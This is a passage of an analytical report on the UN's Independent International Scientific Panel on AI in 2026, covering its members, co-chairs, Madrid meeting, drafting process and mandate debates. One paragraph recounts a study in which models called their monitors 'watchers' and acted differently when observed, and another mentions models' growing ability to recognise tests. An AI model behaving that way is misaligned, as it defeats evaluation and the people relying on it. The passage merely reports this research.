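The biographies also show few specialists in the safety of advanced AI. Besides Bengio, they mention safety or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) only for Lu and for Maximilian Nickel, a German researcher at Meta. The biographies are only a few sentences long, so other members may have done such work too, but the Panel will probably still need outside experts on both subjects.

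### Who employs them

By a rough count of the jobs given on the official list, 28 of the 40 members work mainly at universities or academic institutes, and three for state-backed research organisations. Ressa runs a news company, and Bilal Mateen, a Pakistani who trained as a doctor, is chief AI officer of the health charity PATH. The remaining seven work mainly for other companies.

| Member | Nationality | Company and role |
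|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft, head of its AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind, AI research and healthcare |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta, research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce, chief scientist |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Sberbank, managing director for human-centric AI |
| Román Orús | Spain | Multiverse Computing, co-founder and chief scientific officer |
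| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | CoastGIS, chief executive |

Savarese is also a professor at Stanford, and Orús has a research post in San Sebastián. Several academics also have business interests. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, for example, and Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions.

Oweke objects to the first four members in the table because their main jobs are at large American technology companies. He writes that governments widely agreed the Panel should be independent of such companies, and adds that some of these firms are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

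His count is correct, although the four jobs differ considerably. Abebe Tadesse's lab applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Barral is a senior director at a company that builds some of the most capable AI models, so she has more obvious reasons to care how the Panel describes them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an employee on the Panel.

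There is a case for including company employees, since companies now do much of the leading research on AI and someone who has worked on large models can spot a mistake that an outsider would miss. But the Panel reviews published research, so confidential knowledge is of limited use to it, and members could get technical advice by consulting company staff informally. An employee with a full seat helps decide what the report says about the products of the company that pays their salary. Four members could not win a vote on their own, but if the Panel works by consensus, even one could delay agreement on a sentence in the report.

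The limits on membership do little about this. None of the four is American on the official list, so they do not count towards the two American seats. The affiliation cap allows two people from each company. It has affected universities more, since Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two members and could not have had a third. The main safeguard is disclosure of interests, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had still not published individual members' declarations in July 2026.

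### The first meeting and the co-chairs

The members met online on 3 March, 19 days after their appointment. The heads of the ITU and UNESCO attended, as did the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

Guterres told the members that their mandate was "intentionally broad" and ran from the most advanced systems to effects that people already feel. He said their first report would be a reference point for the Dialogue and set the standard for later ones. He asked them to help decision-makers move from competing claims to shared facts, and from there to "workable solutions". Helping with solutions is delicate for a body that may not prescribe policy. He also said that AI would shape peace and security, although the resolution keeps military AI out of the Panel's work. He stressed that members had to be independent of the UN, as well as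 of governments and companies.

At the same meeting the members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio comes from a developed country and Ressa from a developing one, as the resolution requires. The Panel did not say in its published account whether anyone else stood or how the vote went.

Bengio won his Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, and he is the world's most cited computer scientist. He founded Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. He had already led two editions of the International AI Safety Report, so he knew how to get a large group of scientists to finish an assessment on time. He was also a member of the board that gives the UN Secretary-General scientific advice, according to Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance*.

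Ressa co-founded Rappler, a Philippine news site, and is a professor at Columbia University. She has seen how technology companies' products affect a country with little say over them, and is used to explaining technical subjects to the public.

Co-chairs Bengio and Ressa emphasise different dangers. When the preliminary report came out in July, Bengio warned in comments published by the United Nations that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Ressa said that the forces behind AI's development would not deliver its benefits. Both were well known for warning about technology before becoming co-chairs. Their reputations help the Panel get attention, but also give a government that dislikes a finding an easy way to question the Panel's balance.

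The co-chairs have limited formal powers. The members elected them "to facilitate" the Panel, according to its FAQ. They chair the Panel's meetings and brief the General Assembly, but the resolution does not give them a final say over the text or authority over other members. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) credits the Panel as a whole as its author and lists the co-chairs among the other members, distinguished only by their title. Neither that report nor the official list of members names any vice-chairs.

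## April 2026: what the Panel decided in Madrid

The Panel's members met in Madrid for three days, seven weeks after electing their co-chairs, according to the United Nations' preliminary report. If the meeting began with the opening ceremony on Wednesday 22 April, it ended on Friday 24 April. The ceremony is the best-documented part of the meeting, but its records mostly cover the hosts' views on AI.

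### The opening in Spain's Congress

Francina Armengol, the Speaker of Spain's lower house, received the Panel in the Constitutional Room of Congress. According to La Moncloa, Guterres joined by video link and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez gave a speech. Foreign minister José Manuel Albares and digital transformation minister Óscar López also attended. Several experts spoke before Sánchez. He mentioned a representative of the University of Santiago de Compostela and "María", presumably Ressa, who had called social networks a "failed State".

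Prime Minister Sánchez complained that five companies, all from one country, held almost 60% of the generative AI market. He spoke of "silent colonialism" and an oligarchy "that only serves its own interests", and wanted "common rules for everyone". The Panel may not argue for rules, and nothing in the co-chairs' later accounts suggests that its members adopted his position.

Sánchez said that the United States had 74% of the world's computing power for AI. The Panel's report gives a similar figure, 75%, but only for the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The Panel warned that such concentration could undermine democratic accountability, and left it to governments to decide what to do about it.

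Sánchez ended with a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He said that advanced models called the humans who monitor them "watchers" in their internal reasoning, and acted differently when they knew someone was observing them. Such behaviour is a subject for the Panel, whose report covers the growing ability of leading models to recognise tests. But Sánchez also drew a political conclusion, that governments must not be mere watchers themselves.

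### Why Spain hosted

In September 2025, Spain, which had co-chaired the negotiations on the mandate, was already offering to take part in the Panel, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Spain will host the next “In Defense of Democracy” summit in 2026* (2025). It offered to host the meeting much later. Sánchez said he wanted to strengthen a multilateral system that was "under attack". He thought the parliament was a fitting place because it was at the heart of national sovereignty.

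The meeting also served partly to promote Spain. The government is paying for the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, a UN project in Valencia, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026). Sánchez told the Panel's members that governments and companies would use the lab to define standards for trustworthy AI. A week before the meeting, López mentioned it in a speech about Spain's leadership in AI, along with the country's AI supervisory agency and its campaign for an EU ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes, according to the ministry (2026).

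The Panel depended on donors for travel. In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks Spain, Germany, Japan and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, for contributions in money or in kind, but does not give amounts or say who paid for the Madrid meeting.

A body that relies on donors to fund its in-person meetings will probably have to give them some publicity in return. A ceremony with the prime minister does the Panel little harm, as long as the host's officials stay out of the drafting. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the members had strictly limited who could enter their meetings and see their documents.

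During the meeting, some members went to a working dinner at IE Tower in Madrid. Manuel Muñiz, the rector of IE University, welcomed them, and his faculty asked about risk assessment, public trust, innovation and the long-term effects of AI on society. The exchange was informal and did not give the Panel a regular way of getting outside advice, which Bengio still described in June as something the Panel might set up.

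### How much anyone outside knows

The Panel does not appear to have published a work plan or minutes from Madrid. Its website has pages for its report, members, timeline, frequently asked questions and resources, but none for a plan. At a meeting in June, Britain asked the co-chairs how they were developing a work plan and how they would choose research questions for the rest of their three-year terms. Neither co-chair answered before the meeting ended.

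Most of what is known about the Madrid decisions comes from what Bengio and Ressa told the General Assembly on 19 June, eight weeks later. The only full text of their remarks is an automatic transcript from UN Transcripts. It gives Bengio's name as "Banjo" and Ressa's first name as "Myriam". Those errors are harmless, but the software could also have dropped a "not" and reversed the meaning of a sentence.

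The preliminary report confirms some of what they said, including the long in-person meeting and the report's four parts. Bengio is the only source for the editorial group and the discussion about a lone objector. He was also hardly neutral, since he called Madrid "an unequivocal success" shortly before asking governments to pay for more meetings like it.

### A report in four parts

Bengio said that in the Madrid discussions on scope and structure, the members worked with seven subject areas, each with its own working group. Every member contributed to the outline, he said, and the Panel chose the one it thought would best fulfill its mandate by the deadline. He did not say whether the members approved the final outline in Madrid or only began it there.

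| Part | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why this moment? | 3 pages | A definition of AI, a comparison with earlier technologies such as electricity, and the case for an independent assessment |
| 2. What does the evidence show? | 13 pages | Eight broad findings, for example that only a handful of companies and other organisations have trained the most advanced models |
| 3. Findings by domain | 18 pages | A chapter on each of the seven subject areas |
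| 4. Gaps and next steps | 2 pages | Seven areas where the evidence is too weak for firm conclusions, the limits of the mandate, and future work |

Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had organised the report around "the questions the world is actually asking" rather than academic convention. The first two parts are organised this way, but the third, which takes up half of the 36 pages, is divided by working group.

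That division suited the short drafting period because seven groups could write at the same time. It also lets readers go straight to what they need. A minister might read the three-page summary and the eight findings, while a labour ministry official might turn to the chapter on the economy.

The drawback is that some topics come up twice. The second part has a finding on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, and the governance chapter in the third part returns to how poorly existing tests measure their risks, so someone had to make sure the two passages agreed.

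The short fourth part lists gaps in the research. On employment, for instance, the members wrote that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about the shape of AI's effects. The Panel cannot commission studies to fill these gaps, but a government or foundation deciding what to fund could start from the list.

### The editorial group

Bengio said the editorial group came out of "organic discussions" in Madrid, so it was probably not on the agenda. It has at least one volunteer from each working group, so at least seven people. They make urgent editorial decisions, help the working groups communicate, and pick up tasks that nobody else is doing. The group met once a week, and any other Panel member could join. The working groups and the full Panel also met weekly, so most members had two or three meetings a week.

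Forty people cannot settle every overlap between chapters in one weekly call, especially when the subject changes as they write. Two weeks before Madrid, for example, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the general public. Ressa said at the launch of the preliminary report that it includes a box on the model, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*.

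The model mattered to the groups working on AI science, security and governance, so someone had to decide where to discuss it and how much to include. Bengio did not say how the Panel handled this, but a small group can settle this kind of problem quickly.

The members did not have time to fix every error. The reference list includes the same article about chatbots that flatter users twice in a row. In the governance chapter, a remark about weak methods for evaluating AI refers readers to the section on how few organisations train advanced models, instead of the preceding section, which covers measurement. Small slips like these happen when editors combine seven drafts in a hurry.

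A group of volunteers can also gain more influence than anyone intended. The members with the most free time probably had the most say in late changes. Open meetings help only those who can attend, and attending is harder for members in distant time zones. Bengio did not name the volunteers, so outsiders cannot check whether they were mostly computer scientists or mostly from rich countries.

### What happens if one member objects

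In Madrid the members also considered what to do if one of them disagreed with a conclusion so strongly that it "could hold off the whole thing", as Bengio put it. The resolution did not cover this case, and a single holdout could have delayed the report past the Global Dialogue.

Their answer was a sign-off at the end of the writing period, when each member has time to read the whole text and then gives what Bengio called a "go/no-go". A member who still disagrees can have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but cannot stop the others from publishing. It is unclear from Bengio's wording whether the members settled the details in Madrid or only raised the problem there.

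Suppose a draft says AI has already made it harder for young people to find work in some countries, and one member thinks the supporting studies are too small. She can challenge the sentence during drafting and bring other evidence. Her colleagues may add a caveat or specify which countries the studies cover. If she is still not satisfied but the other 39 members are, the sentence stays. She then declines to sign off, and the Panel publishes on time with her disagreement at the end.

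A government official reading the report would learn from this that nearly all of the members accept the finding and that at least one qualified person does not. If the Panel had required unanimity, the report might have included nothing about young workers. The Oxford proposal had reserved a similar right for governments, but scientists are better placed to judge a study.

Bengio did not say whether the Panel would print an objector's name and reasons or only note that someone disagreed. He also did not say how many objections it would take to remove a finding. He spoke of "a sufficient majority", which could mean 21 members or 35. The exact threshold would matter if 15 members objected, but not if only one did.

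Nobody used the procedure for the preliminary report, and the published text has no dissent at the end. Bengio said the 40 members "managed to negotiate". In its disclaimer to the report, the United Nations describes "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Ressa went further at the launch and called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer is a safer guide to how far the members agree, because it is part of the text they approved.

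Because of the disclaimer, a member with a modest objection had little reason to refuse to sign off, since she could accept the report as a whole and keep her doubts about one paragraph to herself. From the sign-off, readers can therefore learn only of disagreements strong enough for a member to break with the group in public. If the members were divided 30 to 10 on how to interpret a set of studies, and all ten could accept the wording, readers would not know.

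The sign-off also gives a determined objector some bargaining power. The members of a new body don't want a public split in their first report, so they have a reason to weaken a sentence until the last critic accepts it. Ressa described something like this in June, saying that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

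Some of that caution is healthy because it removes weakly supported claims. But it can also remove well-supported claims that a few members dislike, and nobody can tell from the finished text which kind was removed.

### Seventy days to publication

The Panel released its report 70 days after the opening in Madrid, exactly ten weeks. The members had much less than that for writing.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the opening | Event |
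|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 0 | The Madrid meeting opens |
| 28 May | 36 | Date of company data that the report cites, so members were still adding evidence |
| 19 June | 58 | Bengio speaks of the sign-off in the past tense |
| 1 July | 70 | The Panel publishes the preliminary report |
| 6 July | 75 | The Global Dialogue opens in Geneva |

If the meeting ended on 24 April and the sign-off was over by 19 June, the members had at most eight weeks to write, negotiate and read the whole text. Ressa said at the launch that they wrote it "in about a month and a half", which fits those dates. She added that its figures ran only through May, which already felt "like a while ago".

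That left UN staff less than two weeks for the final production work. The Panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. Delegates who read neither language had to rely on the three-page summary to prepare for Geneva.

### From annual report to preliminary report

The Panel had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July but published a preliminary one instead. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported in *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* that a "fuller, comprehensive report" would follow in 2027.

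No available source dates the decision to call the report a preliminary assessment. Bengio told the Assembly that it had been "clear from the beginning" that the first report could not be comprehensive, and that "we decided to deliver a preliminary assessment". The first remark is about how much the members thought they could do, and the second gives no date. They could plausibly have made the decision in Madrid, where they discussed scope with the deadline ten weeks away, but neither co-chair said so.

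After the meeting, IE University wrote that the Panel was working on a "first output" for July. The university may have chosen those words because the members had already dropped the idea of an annual report, or its press office may have been vague. By 19 June both co-chairs were routinely using the word "preliminary", but at that day's briefing the delegates of Ethiopia and the Holy See still said they were looking forward to the "first annual report".

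The label also matters legally, because if the July document was not an annual report, then strictly speaking the Geneva Dialogue took place without the presentation that resolution 79/325 requires. No delegation complained about this in June, and several praised the members for doing so much in so little time. Most governments probably preferred a short report in Geneva to none.

Calling the report preliminary made it easier for the members to leave subjects out and to correct mistakes later. The label also gives a government that dislikes a finding an excuse to wait for the full version. At the launch, Guterres called the report a "down payment" and told governments not to wait. The members have 306 days between the report's publication and the opening of the second Dialogue on 3 May 2027, more than four times as long as they had after Madrid.

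## April to June 2026: what the report would and would not cover

The Panel's members had to decide what to leave out of the report as they wrote it. Resolution 79/325 set a broad subject, the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and excluded military uses and policy prescription, but it did not list topics. The members divided the subject among the seven working groups, whose areas the Panel listed in a press release on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

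### The seven subject areas

One group covered AI science, advances and trajectories: how current systems work, what they can do, how fast they are improving and where they may be in a few years. Governments need this information because laws take years to pass. If a parliament writes rules for chatbots that answer questions while companies move on to agents that write software and make payments, the rules will be out of date before they apply.

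The group on societal applications examined where, and under what conditions, AI helps in practice in science, health, education and agriculture. For example, a health ministry considering an AI tool that detects eye disease needs to know whether the tool works for the country's population and whether clinics can treat the patients it identifies. According to the United Nations' preliminary report, a screening programme in India saved people's sight in combination with an existing care network.

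Economic implications include jobs, productivity and development. The group asked which work AI changes, whether gains in single tasks add up to growth, and who receives the money. The last question matters particularly to finance ministries because many governments depend on taxing wages. If income shifts from workers to the owners of AI systems, those governments could lose revenue just when they need to pay for retraining.

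The area called "security, systems and environmental implications" oddly groups cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI with electricity and water use, minerals and electronic waste. Governments usually have different officials protect the power grid from hackers and decide whether it can supply another data centre. The finished chapter has one bullet point on the environment, while the box on cyberattacks runs to more than a page.

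The group on human rights, information and democracy dealt with surveillance, discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots that persuade people. An electoral commission, for example, might need to know how much harm a fake recording can do if it appears two days before a vote.

Another group worked on "cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety". It asked how well AI serves people who speak less common languages, how AI companions affect people who rely on them, and what dangers children face. Language can also affect safety. The Panel cites research in which a machine translation system mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A hospital should know about such errors before it uses the software with patients.

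The last group covered management, governance and reliability: how to test AI systems, which laws and voluntary codes exist, whether they work, and what skills a country needs to supervise AI. A government considering copying another country's AI law would want to know whether that law has worked.

The Panel needs some justification for covering this area, because governments dropped assessments of AI governance from its mandate in 2025. It can argue that whether a rule reduces harm is a question about AI's risks and impacts, which the mandate includes. That reading is reasonable, but it brought the members close to giving advice.

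### How the Panel chose them

According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that the whole Panel had selected the areas. The members looked for the most pressing themes that were relevant to policy and would need countries to work together. He stressed policy relevance because researchers write about many things that have no bearing on the decisions governments will have to make. He did not say which themes the members had considered and rejected.

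The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could have taken its topics from an existing list. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly set out seven themes for the Global Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, and open-source software. In its FAQ, the panel suggests five of these as possible subjects for its own work.

The Panel's list includes farming, the environment and child safety, which are not among the Dialogue's themes, though all three could fit under its broad heading of social and economic implications. The report has no chapter on making national approaches to AI governance compatible, which is one of the Dialogue's themes, and it covers open-source AI in one page of the governance chapter. The Panel's list is more concrete and probably more useful to individual ministries. It is less convenient for a diplomat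 preparing for a session of the Dialogue, who may have to collect material from several chapters.

The members also had to guess what governments wanted to know, because governments could not formally tell the co-chairs until 19 June, when the report was nearly finished.

### The briefing of 19 June

The briefing, the co-chairs' first update to the Assembly, lasted about two and three-quarter hours. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, chaired it and asked delegates to raise their doubts openly. Thirty-five delegations spoke, four of them for groups of countries. The transcript shows no American speaker.

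Each country had three minutes and each group five, after which the microphone switched off. Bengio and Ressa replied after the first 11 speakers and again after the other 24. Many delegations asked several questions, including about the Panel's methods and independence, so a large share of the questions went unanswered. Baerbock invited delegations to send questions in writing and said the Panel would report back after Geneva.

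By then, the members had signed off on the text. Delegates had not seen the report and could no longer influence it, although several spoke as if its contents were still open. The United Arab Emirates asked whether the report would cover people with disabilities and the use of AI in humanitarian work, but neither co-chair replied. When Indonesia asked about differences between generations, Ressa said the report did not specifically address them but did discuss adapting AI education to different age groups.

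A briefing in May would have been more useful, because the members could still have added a missing subject or explained why they had decided against it. As it was, the delegates' requests could affect only the thematic briefs and the 2027 report.

### Military uses

Russia's delegate told the co-chairs that the Panel's work must "pertain purely to the non-military area", repeating what Russia had said when the Assembly adopted the resolution. Bengio agreed that the mandate required this and said the report did not cover military applications.

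He then explained why the report would still cover cyberattacks. He said the most advanced AI systems can now help people without expert skills attack computer networks, and that the knowledge that lets a system write software also lets it find ways to break it. Criminals and terrorists, as well as armies, can use that ability. Because the technology is often the same, the Panel decides whether to cover a danger mainly by asking who might cause it.

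| Use of AI | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A criminal gang shuts down a hospital's computers | Yes |
| An army's cyber unit attacks a power station in a war | No |
| A terrorist group tries to make a dangerous virus | Yes |
| A state develops a biological weapon | No |
| A weapon selects and attacks targets by itself | No |

The members confirmed most of this in the final part of the report, where they wrote that they had not addressed military applications or lethal autonomous weapons. They also excluded malicious uses of chemistry and biology that concern the military. But they listed chemical and biological attacks by "non-State actors" (groups or individuals not acting for a government) among the dangers that need more research.

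This rule is hard to apply to hackers who work for a government in peacetime. They may steal money or secrets, as criminals do, but on the orders of a security service, and often nobody can prove who sent them. Bengio did not discuss this case. In its box on Claude Mythos Preview, the Panel mostly avoids the problem by describing the software flaws that advanced models found. That approach is sensible, because the flaws matter to a hospital and a country needs to repair them whoever exploits them.

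The Panel still has to assess how AI concentrates power in a few companies and countries, and military strength is part of that power. Bengio told reporters on 1 July that if AI kept improving rapidly, economic power, military power and influence over public opinion could all become tools of domination, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The Panel can examine only economic power and influence over opinion, so its account of the danger will be incomplete.

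The UN General Assembly addresses military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which in turn excludes civilian AI. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Guterres then produced a report on what military AI means for international peace and security, based on the views of member states. Because the report collects governments' views, it is no substitute for a scientific assessment. Anyone who wants to understand a system with both civilian and military uses will have to combine two UN processes, one for civilian AI and one for military AI.

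### Should the Panel recommend anything?

Delegations disagreed most clearly about whether the Panel should give advice. Governments had agreed in the resolution that its report must be "non-prescriptive", but many still wanted recommendations.

| Delegation | What it said on 19 June |
|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations" |
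| China, for itself | Wanted practical recommendations and examples of good international cooperation |
| Morocco | Wanted the Panel to explain how to close the gap in AI between countries |
| Philippines | Wanted recommendations for developing countries on each subject |
| India | Warned against "policy prescription" and asked for strict adherence to the mandate |
| Switzerland | Said it was not the Panel's role to draft political recommendations |
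| EU and Britain | Asked how the Panel would signal a need for action without exceeding its mandate |

India had also aligned itself with the Group of 77's statement, so that morning it supported both a request for recommendations and a warning against them. The group's members evidently do not all want the same thing from the Panel.

There is a good argument for the group's request. A government with its own AI institute can read a finding and work out what to do about it, but Uganda's delegate said developing countries lacked even the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI. An assessment that only presents evidence leaves them with much of the work of deciding how to respond. Algeria asked where countries with limited resources should concentrate their efforts. Ministers with small budgets need to know this, but neither co-chair answered.

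#### The co-chairs' reply

Bengio answered the general question by saying that the Panel does not make recommendations. If it did, he said, it would be "very quickly politicized" and would find it hard to stick to the facts. He said the Global Dialogue was the place for countries to bring their values and choices. After he replied, China, Kenya, the Philippines and Bangladesh still asked for recommendations or referred to them, perhaps because they were reading from prepared statements.

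Ressa was less consistent. She told the delegates that making policy was "your job", but according to the automatic transcript, she said a moment later, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". She may have misspoken, or the software may have transcribed her incorrectly. At the launch on 1 July, she said that the Panel gave governments "the evidence and the options" and did not prescribe.

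An Al Jazeera reporter asked at the launch why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio repeated that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. He said they would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, a remark that IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* also reported. He said that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

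That example is weaker than it sounds, because the IPCC does not recommend policies either. The wrangling comes from governments' line-by-line approval, which the AI Panel already avoids. Declining to give advice did not prevent those arguments at the IPCC, and it may not protect the AI Panel from a government that dislikes a finding.

Bengio's conclusion still seems right, but for other reasons. Forty people from 37 countries can more easily agree on whether AI agents disobey instructions than on whether to ban the agents. A list of recommended laws would also have strengthened the American argument that the UN should not govern AI. Ressa similarly told reporters that the report's restraint made it "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

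Outside the Panel, both co-chairs argue for policies. Bengio told reporters this was proper because scientists needed to take part in the public debate. But it makes it harder to tell the co-chairs' own views from the Panel's. At the launch, Ressa had to point out that she was not speaking as co-chair when she said that citizens should act if their governments did not.

#### Can a finding point to an action without prescribing it?

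The EU and Britain had asked the more difficult question of how the Panel could tell governments that they need to act when the evidence clearly shows it. Bengio told the EU only that the members had kept this line in mind throughout their work. Britain raised the issue again later in the meeting and received no further answer.

The Panel can inform policy without prescribing it if it describes what is likely to happen under each option and leaves the choice to governments. On the testing of advanced models, for example, the members wrote that without independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", but they did not tell anyone to create a testing agency. A government can keep trusting the companies or decide that it needs independent assessment. The Panel could also compare the costs and results of different kinds of testing agency without prescribing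 one, which would help Uganda or Algeria considerably.

The members did not always keep to this, and some of their sentences are hard to tell from recommendations. In the report's second part, they wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that rules on liability and incident reporting "need to" take account of who controls an agent. Elsewhere they wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems.

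The boldest example is in the chapter on human rights, which describes the "most urgent governance shift required" as one from content moderation to system architecture. This means that governments should regulate the systems that target and amplify persuasive material and worry less about individual posts. Ressa called this the strongest "directional claim" in the report. It may be good advice, but it ranks one change above all others, and a government could reasonably care more about, for example, images of child abuse.

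The claim also goes further than the evidence. The members admitted in the report's list of research gaps that evidence on how well governance instruments work in practice "remains thin". If so, they cannot yet know that regulating systems works better than removing posts. They could have written that current rules mostly deal with individual posts, explained why those rules may fall behind, and noted that few studies have tested the alternatives.

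In the governance chapter, the members called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI companies, governments and scientists, without citing a study. The wording is mild, but a UN body that praises a UN forum will look partial to anyone who already thinks the UN is overreaching.

So the Panel can point to an action without prescribing it, provided it has evidence about what the action would achieve. Without that evidence, members can offer only their own judgement and are most likely to end up giving advice.

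### Opportunities and risks

India's delegate said risks deserved careful study but "should not become the sole focus" of the Panel's work, and wanted equal attention to how developing countries could use AI in health, education, farming and public services. Morocco asked the co-chairs to explain "what AI does for development and not just the ensuing risks".

Others were more worried. Poland and Latvia asked which risks were the most acute, and France encouraged the members not to be afraid to sound the alarm. These concerns did not split clearly between rich and poor countries. Kenya spoke about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and Algeria about systems that were becoming too powerful. Latvia also asked whether the Panel had found any overlooked opportunities. Bengio replied to the question about risks, but neither co-chair directly answered the one about opportunities.

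Ressa said the members had argued over the same issue. Those from developing countries had a strong voice in looking for opportunities, she said, while the scientists also knew the dangers. The executive summary defines a "balanced" analysis as one that weighs data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This differs from what India requested, because a fair reading of the evidence may produce more pages on risks than on benefits, or the reverse.

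The report gives more space to risks and problems than to benefits. Only one of the eight broad findings in its second part deals mainly with benefits, and it is about the conditions AI needs to be useful. The chapter on societal applications is the most positive of the seven. The co-chairs' statements in the press release that Xinhua quoted were mostly warnings.

The members made general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, the report's main topic. But in science, health, education and farming, they found that the most reliable gains came from systems built for one task, such as reading a medical scan. A report mainly about general-purpose models will therefore tend to cover the dangers of those models more than the benefits of single-task systems.

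There is a case for leaning that way. Companies already advertise the benefits of their products, and few independent bodies collect evidence of harm for every government. Some mistakes with AI may also be irreversible. But India's point is still strong. In a country with few doctors, people may die because a clinic did not use a good screening tool, and a government that has read only about the dangers may never buy it. The Panel would serve such countries better if it assessed the harm from not using AI as carefully as the harm from using it.

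### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Britain asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating other work, and named the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Britain had a stake in the answer because its technology department hosts the Safety Report's secretariat, according to the UK government (2024).

The two reports overlap most in the Panel's areas on AI science and security and in the parts of its governance chapter that deal with testing, and hardly at all on farming, schools or minority languages. In its FAQ, the Panel describes its position as "distinct and complementary" to existing efforts, but does not mention the Safety Report.

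Baerbock was already closing the meeting when Ressa asked for one more minute to answer the question. She called the Safety Report "one of the very significant sources" on AI's capabilities and risks, and said the Panel had relied on its synthesis and would cite it. She did not explain how the two bodies will divide the work in future, and Bengio, who was best placed to do so, did not add anything.

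The members did rely on it, citing it for the weakness of companies' safety testing, the ways AI can depart from human goals, and the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. It appears twice in their reference list.

The Panel had less than three months to write, so it made sense to build on the Safety Report, which was only a few months old. But governments could then count the same evidence twice. An official who reads in both reports that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous AI may think two groups of scientists reached this conclusion separately. In fact, the Panel relied partly on the Safety Report, and the same person chaired or co-chaired both groups. The Panel could prevent this by stating, for each major finding on safety, whether its members examined the original studies or adopted the Safety Report's conclusion.

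## April to June 2026: how the report was drafted and kept independent

According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that the members wrote the report through a weekly round of online meetings. Each member ranked the seven working groups and joined the one where they thought they could contribute most. If everyone joined only one, each group had about six people to write its chapter.

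A volunteer in each group acted as facilitator, keeping the group on schedule, making sure drafts circulated and raising problems at the weekly meeting of the full Panel. Another member often spoke for the group if that made more sense. Bengio stressed that facilitators had no extra say over the text.

The members also agreed unanimously that all 40 of them could read every group's drafts, attend its meetings and follow its decisions. A specialist in children's rights, for example, could challenge a passage on AI in schools while another group was still writing it. According to the United Nations' preliminary report, most members had two or three meetings a week, and the Panel had held more than 60 meetings online by July.

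Letting members choose their subjects could not give the Panel expertise it lacked, though people tend to work harder on subjects they have chosen. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, Ressa said that Leslie Teo, the only member the official biographies identify as an economist, had taken his colleagues through much of the economic material. Computer scientists can learn a lot from one economist, but they are poorly equipped to spot his mistakes.

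### How the members chose and checked evidence

The Panel did not explain in its report how its members selected studies. A week after publication, Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, pointed out that the Panel had not set out a method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities or reaching decisions when members disagreed. It had not published rules of procedure either. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

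A written method for assessing sources could be simple. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that public health reviewers grade studies with a standard scoring system before using them for policy. The International AI Safety Report has looser criteria. Its writers do not require peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before publication. They choose sources for their originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views.

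The Panel's members seem to have worked in a similar way. Their 386 references include articles in *Science* and *Nature*, papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed, safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, news reports and a blog post by Google's chief executive.

There are good reasons to accept such a wide range of sources. Journals publish too slowly to keep up with new models, and a strict rule could exclude much of the evidence from poorer countries, where data is scarcer. But readers then need to know how the members told good sources from bad ones.

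Evidence from AI companies is the hardest to judge. The Panel warned in its report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel's claims about AI's capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of their examples is an estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is growing. This isn't their strongest example, because the estimate comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models but does not sell them.

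The objection fits Claude Mythos Preview better. The members cite two pages on it by Anthropic, its developer. They also cite Mozilla, which used the model to make its Firefox browser more secure, so they had some evidence from outside Anthropic.

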